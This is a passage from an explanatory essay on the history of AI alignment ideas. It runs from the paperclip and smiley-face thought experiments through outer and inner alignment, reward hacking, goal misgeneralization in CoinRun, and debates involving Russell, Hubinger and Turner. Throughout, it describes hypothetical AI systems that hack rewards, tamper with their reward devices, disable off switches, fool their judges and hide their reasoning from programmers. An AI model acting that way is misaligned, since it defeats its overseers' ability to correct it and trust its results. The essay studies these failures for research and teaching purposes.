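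Suppose the AI gives success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. It makes its paperclips, counts them, and puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million. If it stops there, the expected value is

1 − 0.000001 = 0.999999.

Now suppose that another check would catch nine out of ten possible mistakes, and that the AI could correct any it found. The doubt falls to one in ten million, and the expected value becomes

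1 − 0.0000001 = 0.9999999.

The gain is only 0.0000009, but if checking has no downside for the AI, it checks. The next check might gain 0.00000009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so the AI may build enormous computers to look for obscure ways in which it could have miscounted. Those computers use up matter and energy that people need, but the AI's goal doesn't include that harm.

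The argument depends heavily on checks not reducing the value. If every check reduces it by 0.0000001, the first is still worthwhile, because it adds nine times as much as it takes away. The second takes away slightly more than it adds, so the AI stops. Bostrom acknowledged this in 2012, when he wrote that an AI asked for 32 paperclips could go on testing them for ever "if there were no relevant cost". In *Superintelligence* he made an exception for AIs with a special kind of motivation, or with a penalty for plans that affect too much of the world.

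Designers would have to decide what to penalize. If they penalized the AI for its own electricity use, it might build a second machine with a separate supply. But the AI has so little left to gain by this stage that even a crude penalty could be enough, unless it found a way to avoid it completely.

People often suggest making an AI that *satisfices*, meaning it settles for a result that is good enough. Danaher distinguished two versions. The first asks for between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips, which doesn't help much because the AI can still doubt whether the number is in that range. The second asks for a 95 per cent chance of success, which removes the reason for endless checking because an ordinary production run would have a better chance than that.

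Bostrom objected that the AI might not choose the method a human would. Taking over the planet's steel industry could also give a 95 per cent chance of success, and so could building a second AI that maximizes. This objection is weaker than the one about checking. A satisficer has no reason to reject the destructive plan, but unlike a maximizer, it has no reason to prefer it either. Its behaviour would depend on which acceptable plan it found first, and for a million paperclips that plan could easily be to run an existing factory. Discussing such possibilities, Danaher wrote that he didn't know "what to make of all this".

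A member of Grace's reading group proposed a more direct instruction, which was to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. He argued that an AI unable to understand those conditions couldn't understand "make 10 paperclips" either. But programmers could define a paperclip far more easily than the world going on as usual, where people routinely buy steel, close factories and switch machines off.

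## How did the stories lead to a research problem called outer alignment?

Between 2014 and 2020, researchers restated the worry about wishes and paperclips in forms that people could test or prove theorems about. These versions mostly left out the galaxy and the superintelligence. Researchers used several other names for the problem before anyone called it outer alignment.

### Friendly AI, value loading and value specification

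"Friendly AI" named the finished product and gave researchers little idea of what to work on first. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a narrower "value-loading problem", which was how to get human values into a machine so that it will pursue them. MIRI announced a technical agenda on 23 December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The early version of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, had a section called "The Value Learning Problem". They renamed the section "Value Specification" in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

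Both versions also had a section on error-tolerant designs. Value specification means getting the objective right, and error tolerance means making sure that people survive if it is wrong. Taylor et al. (2016) kept both names in an agenda on machine learning, but added that the distinction can blur because people also value avoiding a catastrophe caused by a programmer's mistake.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed" even if its formal specification poorly matches what people intended. He discussed teaching values through labelled examples, as the engineers do in the smiley-face case, and building machines that model their operators' preferences and act on them.

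Bostrom's favoured design, adapted from one by Daniel Dewey, was a machine that is unsure what its goal is. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains it with Bostrom's example of an envelope. Somebody has put a description of some values in the envelope, and the machine's goal is to realise those values, but it has not read the description. It gives each possible description a probability and judges a plan by its average score across the descriptions, weighted by those probabilities.

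Suppose the machine assigns a 90 per cent probability to the goal in the envelope being to make paperclips and a 10 per cent probability to it being for people to flourish. Turning the Earth into paperclips would score 100 in the first case and −10,000 in the second, for an average of −910. Running one ordinary factory would score 1 and 0, for an average of 0.9, so the machine runs the factory. This cautious choice depends on how the designers scale the two scores against each other.

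Somebody also has to define what counts as evidence about the envelope's contents, and Petersen notes that much of the original problem recurs in that definition. The machine may even have an incentive to conclude that the envelope contains something easy to achieve. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the machine comes to want the world as it is instead of believing that the world is as it wants.

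Hibbard also contributed to this work with a design he published in 2012. According to Petersen, Bostrom seemed to prefer it to ordinary reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner rewarded for seeing paperclips could earn its reward by taping a photograph of them in front of its camera. Hibbard's design instead scores the agent's estimate of the actual world, where the photograph adds no paperclips.

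### A robot in an office

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made the subject much more ordinary. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they thought that arguing about superintelligent agents could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They wanted problems that people could study with the machine learning of the time, so they imagined a robot that cleans an office and described five ways it could go wrong:

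| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | The paperclip machine uses up what people need |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | A machine makes smiles instead of happy people |
| Scalable oversight | Learn from whether the user seems happy, because a thorough inspection takes hours | Hibbard's machine learns from happy faces |
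| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | None |
| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, having never seen one | The Army's network meets new photographs |

Amodei and colleagues grouped the problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight is needed when the designers know the right objective but checking it often is impractical. The last two problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, concern a robot that has the right objective but does damage while learning or has learned from too little data.

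The smiley-face case involves several of these problems. The smile detector encounters objects unlike its training photographs, which is distributional shift. Once the engineers use its output as the reward, a powerful machine has reason to search for objects that fool it, which is reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues warned more generally that a learned reward function may give extremely high scores to a few strange inputs, and that a system trying to score highly may find them.

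"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addresses the idea behind the reading-group member's instruction to make ten paperclips and leave the world alone in its discussion of side effects. Designers can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but they can't list everything it might break. They could instead penalize any difference between the current state of an office and its original state. But then the robot would resist changes people made, and might put back every chair somebody moved.

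A better penalty compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This lets people move their own chairs, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box, because letting go could do damage. The penalty also depends on how the designers describe the office. A spinning fan counts as constant change if they record the position of its blades, but not if they record only that it is on.

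Reward hacking can start with a reasonable measurement. A designer might notice that a cleaning robot usually cleans more when it uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues connected this to Goodhart's law, the observation in economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The call-centre manager who gave a bonus for short calls made the same mistake.

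Citations document some of the older literature's influence. Amodei and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* as the source of the extreme scenarios they wanted to avoid. They also cite the 2008 chapter in which Yudkowsky published the smiley-face case, as an example of concern about the long-term effects of AI. For side effects, they refer to Stuart Armstrong's informal 2012 work on machines that have little impact. They describe reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward, and they credit MIRI with studying wireheading "at a more philosophical level". Their references on avoiding wireheading include a paper by Hibbard.

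The other resemblances are weaker evidence of influence. Machine-learning researchers had already written extensively about distributional shift and safe exploration, so they need not have gotten either idea from the tank story. Reward hacking also had independent sources. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

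Researchers could now build small versions of these problems, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) did in simple simulated environments. When the visible reward differed from the intended goal, the two learning algorithms it tested scored well on the reward but failed to achieve the goal. Shane Legg, who had told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence wouldn't be so stupid, was a co-author. The algorithms had no mechanism for dealing with a wrong reward, so their failure is weak evidence about how a machine that understands people would behave.

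An office cleaning robot is also easy to stop. Amodei and colleagues expected the problems to become more serious as systems acted more independently, but their cleaning examples don't show that a machine could gain enough power to keep people from correcting it.

### King Midas and the coffee

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, preferred the story of King Midas. Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and he starves because his food turns to gold too. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell compared this wish to a system that optimizes an objective covering only some of the variables it controls. The system will often set the other variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

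Suppose a delivery company gives a program the goal of minimizing delivery times and doesn't mention its drivers. Longer shifts and faster driving both shorten delivery times, so the program increases both as far as it can. It does this even when saving another minute makes the drivers less safe, because their safety isn't part of its goal.

Russell qualified his claim with the word "often". An Alignment Forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, accepts that the claim is likely to hold when a system pushes some variables to unusual values. It may not hold when the system only has to bring those variables to plausible values. For example, a program that has to deliver every parcel by Friday could leave the drivers' shifts as they are.

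In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell also imagined a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though its errand seems harmless.

Russell's solution was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead, a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He and several colleagues, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, developed this idea as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, the system observes a person's behaviour and works out what reward the person seems to be pursuing.

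A small calculation shows why uncertainty could make the coffee robot leave its switch alone. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan would be worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost her 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it waits and she switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

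The robot does better by waiting. But if it were certain the plan was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting. If its owner also pressed the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting would be worth only 9, and the robot would again have a reason to disable the switch. So the robot's deference depends on its staying uncertain and on its owner usually being right.

In Hibbard's 2001 proposal, a smile was the machine's reward, whereas Russell's machine uses a smile as evidence about what somebody wants. Manufacturing smiling mannequins would give Russell's machine no information about anybody's wishes and would do nothing to fulfil them.

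But the designers still have to tell the machine how behaviour relates to preferences. A woman who lights a cigarette may prefer to smoke, or she may have been trying to quit for years. If the machine assumes that people always do what they want, it will buy her cigarettes, and watching her longer will only make it more confident that she wants them. Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that practical systems were still a long way from understanding people well enough to avoid side effects in general.

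Russell used the story of Midas to explain his proposal, but the technique behind it, inverse reinforcement learning, came earlier. He and Andrew Ng published a paper on it in 2000, before either the smiley-face or the paperclip example existed, so those examples can't have been its source, though they may have given him a new reason to use it.

### Why a second problem was needed

*Concrete Problems* describes how a robot with the right objective can still fail because it experiments recklessly or doesn't understand unfamiliar surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues worried about a robot that understands its new surroundings well but competently pursues a different objective, like the maze program that heads for red objects.

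*Risks from Learned Optimization* begins by distinguishing what people have optimized a thing to do from what, if anything, the thing itself optimizes for. A designer has optimized a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. A trained network may be like the cap, or it may do its own searching. The paper calls a network that searches a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The *base objective* is the one the programmers used in training.

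The programmers choose only the base objective, but after training, the network's actions depend directly on the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguished two problems. In their terms, solving the inner alignment problem means eliminating the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and solving the outer alignment problem means eliminating the gap between the base objective and "the intended goal of the programmers".

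"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that it might be possible to avoid the inner problem by preventing training from producing mesa-optimizers. If nobody can do that reliably, designers will have to solve both problems. The paper is mostly about the inner problem. None of its main sections deals with outer alignment, and it uses the term mainly to identify the problem it leaves aside.

Other writers soon used the term more broadly. Burden and colleagues described the outer alignment problem as a lack of training methods that reward the behaviour people want. In their example, a sufficiently advanced assistant that learns from human approval could get more approval by fooling the people who give it or by taking control of the process that records it. They also classed the best-known scenario in *Superintelligence* as an outer alignment failure, although people disagree about how well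 the division between outer and inner alignment fits the older examples.

### What happens when an objective leaves something out?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned Russell's remark about omitted variables into a theorem. They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. They ask when this trade-off must eventually make the person worse off.

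One of their examples is a website that recommends content. They use four attributes, but a simpler version needs only advertising revenue, *r*, and the well-being of the site's users, *w*. Suppose the resource limit is

r + w ≤ 10.

Well-being can fall below zero, which means the site leaves people worse off than if it did not exist. For either attribute, each unit up to 4 is worth 3 to the designers, and each unit above 4 is worth 1. The designers value the sum across both attributes, but they tell the program to maximize only revenue.

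| Revenue | Well-being | Value of revenue | Value of well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| 6 | 4 | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| 10 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 20 | −10 | 28 | −30 | −2 |

The program looks like a success at first, because revenue is scarce and well-being is plentiful. After revenue passes 6, each further unit adds 1 to true value and destroys 3, so true value falls by 2 while the program's score keeps rising.

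The theorem says that, however low a level of true value someone names, the robot will eventually push true value below it. This needs several conditions:

- More of any attribute is always better for the person, and small changes in an attribute make only small differences to its value.
- The robot's objective leaves out at least one attribute and always rises with the ones it includes.
- Every attribute uses up a limited resource, so giving up some of one makes room for more of another.
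- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, the possible states that reach any given level of value form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The robot keeps the same objective and pushes it as high as it can go, and nobody stops it.

The fourth condition usually holds because of diminishing returns or rising costs. Without it, the conclusion can fail. If every unit of revenue and well-being were always worth 1, the designers' total would stay at 10 however far the program went.

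The fifth condition matters just as much, because without it, omitting something people value is not always harmful. If a law kept well-being from falling below 4, for example, the program would stop with revenue at 6 and leave the designers better off than when they started.

As with the machine that gives no weight to novelty, the omission is disastrous even though the parts of value are just added together. The theorem doesn't require a particular algorithm or a superintelligence either.

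But the theorem doesn't specify how long "eventually" is, and it may be a long time. Users would leave a real website long before it could make them indefinitely miserable. A system could do what the paperclip machine does to Earth only if it had enormous power over the world and nobody could interrupt it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways of helping the robot do good. One is to have it leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. In the example, this is safe but useless, because a well-being of 8 and a revenue of 2 already use up the whole resource.

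Alternatively, people could keep updating the objective. The designers could have the program pursue revenue while revenue is worth more per unit than well-being, then stop it when revenue reaches 4 and true value has risen from 22 to 26. If they returned after revenue had passed 8, they would be worse off than at the start. The plan also assumes that the program doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Finally, the program must let people change its objective, which the coffee robot with the disabled switch would not do.

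The theorem has documented links to the earlier debate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, and they thanked him for his advice. They cited *Superintelligence* and Omohundro's paper on AI drives among warnings about misspecified goals. But they also drew on economists' work on incomplete contracts and on Steven Kerr's 1975 management article, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". People who study organisations had worked on bad incentives long before the paperclip thought experiment.

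### The names in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use other names for outer alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) presents a poorly defined objective as a standard case of the "value alignment problem". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses "misspecified objectives" and cites both *Concrete Problems* and the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Two papers are too few to show how common each term is, but they do show that people can work on the problem without dividing it into outer and inner parts.

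Both papers also compare it to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one person acts on another's behalf but has different interests. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes the same comparison from a legal point of view. It quotes Russell on leaving things out of an objective and cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for the formal version. On this view, the drawbacks of delegating include the work of writing incentives and monitoring the agent, as well as the harm the agent does.

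The comparison is useful but imperfect. An employee usually has interests of her own, such as going home early, so her employer may need to check whether she is following instructions. The recommendation program in the theorem only maximizes revenue, as instructed. Checking whether it follows its instructions would reveal nothing wrong, so the designers have to watch what happens to the things they left out of those instructions.

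## Are the examples about outer alignment or inner alignment?

The paperclip case as Bostrom wrote it is most naturally about outer alignment, but the version Yudkowsky says he had in mind is about inner alignment. The smiley-face case involves both. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives a convenient test for distinguishing the two. If a system does something its designers didn't want and still scores highly on the training reward, the reward was wrong. If it scores poorly because it is competently pursuing something else, the reward may have been right and the system learned the wrong goal.

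The test sorts the older cases as follows:

| Case | Objective people gave the system | Does the bad outcome score highly on it? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip factories cover the Earth | Make paperclips | Yes | Outer |
| The solar system becomes a computer | Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Outer |
| Copies of a permanently smiling human face | Produce smiles | Yes | Outer |
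| Tiny smiley-faces: the powerful machine | Produce whatever the detector classes as a smile | Yes | Outer |
| Tiny smiley-faces: the detector | Agree with people's labels | No | Inner, in the loose sense |
| Tiny molecules shaped like paperclips | Something else, perhaps quite sensible | Probably not | Inner |

The first verdict assumes that Bostrom's programmers wrote the wrong goal directly into the machine, which is the natural reading of a mistake in "designing its goal system". In that case, there was no training during which the machine could have learned a different goal.

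The tiny smiley-faces example has two rows because the engineers build both a detector and a powerful machine that maximizes the detector's output. Taken alone, the machine is an outer alignment failure, while the detector is a case of correct labels producing the wrong rule. On Hubinger and colleagues' strict usage, the detector can't have an inner alignment problem, because it sorts pictures and doesn't search for plans.

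The detector's "No" in the table also depends on an assumption about how people would have labelled a molecular smiley-face, since nobody ever labelled one. If the objective consists only of the labels that exist, the smiley-face has no score and the test gives no answer. This problem affects objectives based on labels or human approval, which designers rely on when they can't write a formula. It doesn't affect a count of paperclips, which applies to any possible world.

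### Paperclips that nobody asked for

In a December 2018 tweet, Yudkowsky repeated what he had told Sam Harris about a random-looking goal that paperclip-shaped molecules happen to satisfy best. He called this "utter alignment failure".

Yudkowsky has also told a longer version. A company trains a research AI, perhaps to obey orders safely, and the AI seems to be learning to do so. Nobody can read its preferences, because they depend on neural networks that interpret the output of other neural networks. The programmers catch six of the system's attempts to develop ways of hiding its thoughts, but miss the seventh. Eventually the AI remakes everything within reach to suit a goal that may have begun as something about a reward counter on a computer chip. The story involves no paperclip company, and he called the idea of a paperclip-factory AI silly and a distortion of his example.

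In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the example, and called the lesson they drew from it "false and not valuable". This baffled some readers. One, who knew the usual version from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and popular introductions to AI risk, asked *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* on LessWrong and wrote of beginning to "question my own sanity". Someone replied that people training an AI can communicate a goal only very imprecisely, much as evolution did with us, so a story in which the AI gets exactly the goal they state is misleading. Another reader wondered why Yudkowsky had let the misunderstanding spread for so long before objecting.

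LessWrong renamed its wiki entry "Squiggle Maximizer" and changed the paperclips in the opening definition to "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". Editors also added a historical note that first stated as fact that the original lesson was about inner alignment. A later edit attributed this claim to Yudkowsky. Much of the entry still describes the older idea. For example, it explains that the machine ignores human life and joy because they "are not specified as goals", which is a problem with the objective.

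One commenter objected that the 2003 texts don't support the new history. Bostrom wrote about programmers making a mistake, and Yudkowsky didn't explain in his email where the goal came from. The commenter thought that "paperclip maximizer" and "squiggle maximizer" were both useful ideas that should have separate names, and that the renaming had removed from the record the version of the paperclip maximizer most people knew.

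The commenter is right about the texts. Yudkowsky's account of what he meant is still plausible, because in 2004 he was already describing an AI that is trained to make humans smile and instead covers the solar system with smiley-faces. But he gave that example a year after the email and his recollection of the paperclips fifteen years after it, and neither shows that Bostrom had misunderstood anything.

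Separate names are useful whatever the history, because the two cases call for different remedies. Better instructions would save the people in Bostrom's version but would not help against a squiggle maximizer, whose designers may have given it excellent instructions. The objection that no company will tell a superintelligence to make unlimited paperclips therefore applies only to Bostrom's version. The usual lesson still has some value, despite Yudkowsky's complaint. A reader of the LessWrong discussion thought a company might well train an AI to maximize "happiness", and any definition of happiness precise enough for a machine could leave out a good deal.

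### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced small, harmless systems that learned a goal their trainers hadn't chosen. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. This was the right objective, but in the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

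They then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The network could still dodge enemies and get through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Moving right had earned exactly the same rewards in training as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, shows why success rates can be misleading here. An agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a program that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent, since coins often lie along the route. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the whole difference, so its success rate doesn't show that it had half-learned the right goal. The agent went past coins without seeking them out, and in one level it got stuck jumping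 against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

The training method has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to run right, but neither had learned to value the coin. Inner alignment compares the training objective with a single goal of the trained system, but even this simple player seems to have had two goals.

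An agent that merely blunders when the coin moves would be less worrying than one that skilfully does the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues separated these in a small grid world by asking which of two explanations made a path through the grid more likely. They counted a failure as goal misgeneralization if the reward was low and

P(path, if the system is pursuing some goal) > P(path, if it is following a fixed rule without a goal).

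A program that went to the goal's old position had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for a program that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. This calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team repeated the experiment and found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both remedies kept the same reward but trained the agent on levels where "move right" and "get the coin" led to different places. A few smileys marked negative would have helped Hibbard's recogniser in the same way. The CoinRun examples were easy to choose because the designers had deliberately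 placed every coin on the right. Choosing corrective examples is harder when designers don't know what their system has confused with the goal.

CoinRun is the clearest case of inner misalignment here, but only in the loose sense. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a network to search internally for ways to reach its goal, and Langosco and colleagues say they did not show that the CoinRun network does this.

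### Does a trained system have to want its reward?

CoinRun supports the alignment researcher Alex Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the common training methods he discussed would probably not produce "reward optimizers". He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If its task were to eat pizza, it would skip the pizza and take the reward. Training need not produce such an agent because a reward changes the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely, and this can happen without the network representing reward.

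In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner compared reward to a chisel and the trained system to a statue. A good chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. The treat is useful because of what the dog learns from it. Judging a reward by whether it describes the finished behaviour would rule out this method.

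Turner objected to the plan of writing an objective that captures what we want very accurately, training an AI on it, and making the AI care about nothing else. He thought the two terms encouraged this plan. Suppose the designers want diamonds, so they have the AI maximize the number of diamonds an extremely smart person expects its plans to produce. If inner alignment succeeds perfectly, the AI cares about the person's estimate, not about diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the person. The designers must therefore build a judge that a superintelligence can't fool, and Turner was 95 per cent confident that any judge they built would have exploitable errors. He would rather train an AI to care about diamonds directly and not need a perfect judge.

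He also argued that outer alignment is impossible if we take it literally, as a physical device that outputs high numbers only when things are going well. A capable machine that wants high numbers can alter the device. Penalties for tampering don't help much, because the machine can remove them afterwards. Suppose honest work earns 10 a day, or 10,000 over 1,000 days. Tampering costs 1,000 on the first day but lets the machine pay itself 1,000 on each of the other 999:

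999 × 1,000 − 1,000 = 998,000.

This is a good argument against training a machine to maximize a number in a computer. It doesn't apply to Hibbard's 2012 design, which scores the estimated state of the world instead of a recorded number.

Turner's other main argument was that most people are not inner-aligned to their own reward circuits. The human brain has circuits that reinforce behaviour, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate them. By contrast, Turner described a woman with an electrode in her brain for chronic pain who found that pressing its button gave her intense pleasure. She spent whole days pressing it, neglected her family and developed a sore on her finger. Turner concluded that most of us have decent values because we are not inner-aligned in this way, and that researchers who insist on inner alignment are ruling out the only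 process known to have produced human values.

He put the strength of this evidence at roughly one bit, which would change even odds to two to one against the inner-alignment approach. The evidence may be even weaker, because whatever process produced humans would by definition have produced human values. The human case therefore tells us little about whether a similar process in a machine would produce values that humans could live with.

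### Rewarding an AI for smiles

Turner also returned to the question of what happens if people reward an AI whenever it makes them smile. From an outer alignment point of view the plan clearly fails, because an AI that maximizes smiles could paralyse people's faces. Turner replied that this would happen only if training produced an AI that cared mainly about smiles, and nobody had shown that it would. The rewards might instead strengthen many motives, including some about the people who were smiling. He still expected something to go wrong, but he didn't know what.

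One critic answered that training favours compact solutions because a network has limited capacity, so it is more likely to learn a general problem-solving method and a few simple aims than a large collection of separate habits. Those aims would have to match the reward closely during training but could diverge from it later. Turner pointed out that humans are the one known example of general intelligence and don't constantly calculate how to achieve a simple aim. Better definitions of "outer" and "inner" can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what training tends to produce.

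Some people who had used the terms accepted part of the criticism. Hubinger called it "our biggest mistake" that the terminology presumed people would build an aligned system by finding a good objective and then a model that optimizes it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, said that in general he couldn't look at a system and pick out an outer part and an inner part. But he thought an imperfect objective would be enough if, in the situations an AI can reach, the reward tracked what people want so closely that the AI couldn't predict where the two differ. This standard is much easier to meet than the one Turner attacked, although it gets harder as the AI gets better at predicting.

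Turner also wrote a dialogue about a person who rewards an AI for touching gold coins, and Hubinger accepted it as a reasonable representation of his view. In the dialogue, Hubinger's side agrees that the reward could be fine even if a fake video would fool the person giving it, as long as training produces an AI that wants gold coins. But to get that AI, the designers would probably need rewards that rule out silver coins and discourage deception, so they would again have to worry about whether the person can be fooled.

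A LessWrong reviewer agreed with Turner that rewards shape a system without determining its goal, but thought this made alignment harder. If even a perfect objective doesn't determine the AI's goals, designers have less control than they had hoped. Turner replied to such worries that designers don't need a perfect objective or an AI devoted to a single goal. That removes two difficult requirements, but someone still has to learn which rewards produce which motives, which Turner called the bottleneck.

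Turner later added that his claim about reward applied only to "model-free" methods, which don't use a model of the environment to plan ahead. A system that does plan this way, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward, could well pursue reward. Turner has since acknowledged that language models have already learned what reward is from their training text before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

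His arguments are stronger against treating outer and inner alignment as two steps that designers must complete in order than against using the terms to diagnose a failure. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, for example, it is still useful to know that the reward formula was right and that the training levels were too similar.

### Keeping, revising or dropping the distinction

The split between outer and inner alignment is still in use. *The NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), a paper about testing language models on a Nordic system for classifying hospital patients, presents it as a common way to divide the alignment problem. This is some evidence that the terms have spread well beyond LessWrong, but it doesn't show that they are the right terms.

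*Misaligned by Design* (2025) keeps a version of the distinction but finds that the two problems interfere with each other. It concerns programs that classify cases when some mistakes are worse than others. In a medical test, for example, missing a disease may be much worse than a false alarm, so designers might weight the training objective accordingly. The paper's outer problem is getting the program to learn accurate probabilities, and its inner problem is getting it to turn those probabilities into predictions that reflect how bad each mistake is. These terms are analogous to Hubinger and colleagues' but defined differently.

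Weights that correctly express the harm to people can give the program poor incentives to learn. In the medical example, designers might do better to train the program on a different objective and account for those harms afterwards. This fits Turner's point about the chisel, since the objective that best describes what people want isn't necessarily the best one for training.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) drops the comparison of goals, at least for language models. It holds that these models have no goals, intentions or values and only generate outputs by statistical processes. It therefore treats alignment as "constraint engineering", meaning control over the conditions in which models produce outputs and people receive them. The paper warns that researchers who look for solutions inside the machine will neglect the institutions that keep its use accountable.

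The warning about institutions is reasonable even if models have goals. The argument against goals is less convincing, because the CoinRun agent is also just a set of numbers that training has adjusted. Langosco and colleagues could describe it as trying to move right without claiming that it had human-like intentions, and that description correctly predicted it would run through the wall.

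## Would an AI that understands what people mean still go wrong?

The most persistent objection to the smiley-face and paperclip cases is that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also know that nobody wanted what it was doing. Hibbard made a similar objection in 2006. The usual reply is that a machine can know what people want without wanting it itself. That is true of some possible machines, and much of the later argument has therefore been about how the machines people actually build will acquire and store their goals.

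### Loosemore's contradiction

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College, developed the objection furthest. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) names three scenarios he considered incoherent. The "Maverick Nanny" aims to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The "Smiley Tiling Berserker" is Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine, and the "Gobbling Psychopath" is Omohundro's machine, which grabs resources and won't let anyone switch it off.

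Loosemore pointed out that the Nanny would know it makes mistakes. Some of its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut long calculations short. Its programmers tell it that the drip is one of these mistakes. The story continues only if the Nanny answers "I don't care." Loosemore called the assumption behind this answer the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", because the machine treats its conclusions as beyond question while knowing they could be wrong. He thought a superintelligence could not tolerate this contradiction and would redesign itself to remove it.

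*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader's reply to Loosemore on LessWrong, argues that the Nanny story does not need this doctrine. The Nanny can listen to the protest, believe it and update everything it knows about its programmers, but still carry on because the programmers never made it want what they meant.

Suppose a father hopes that a chess program built to win will lose to his daughter. If the program could understand his disappointment, it would learn something about him, but not that its winning move was a mistake by the standard it uses to choose moves. In the same way, the Nanny can tell from the programmers' protest that they dislike the drip, but their protest isn't evidence that the drip fails to produce pleasure. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, the Nanny also has no reason to change its own goal.

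Loosemore's argument does hold for a machine that is uncertain how to apply a term in its goal. If the Nanny were uncertain what "pleasure" covers, the protest could help to resolve that uncertainty, as it would for Bostrom's machine with the unread envelope. But the machine in the smiley-face case has no such uncertainty, because its detector returns an answer for any object.

### Where would the goal be?

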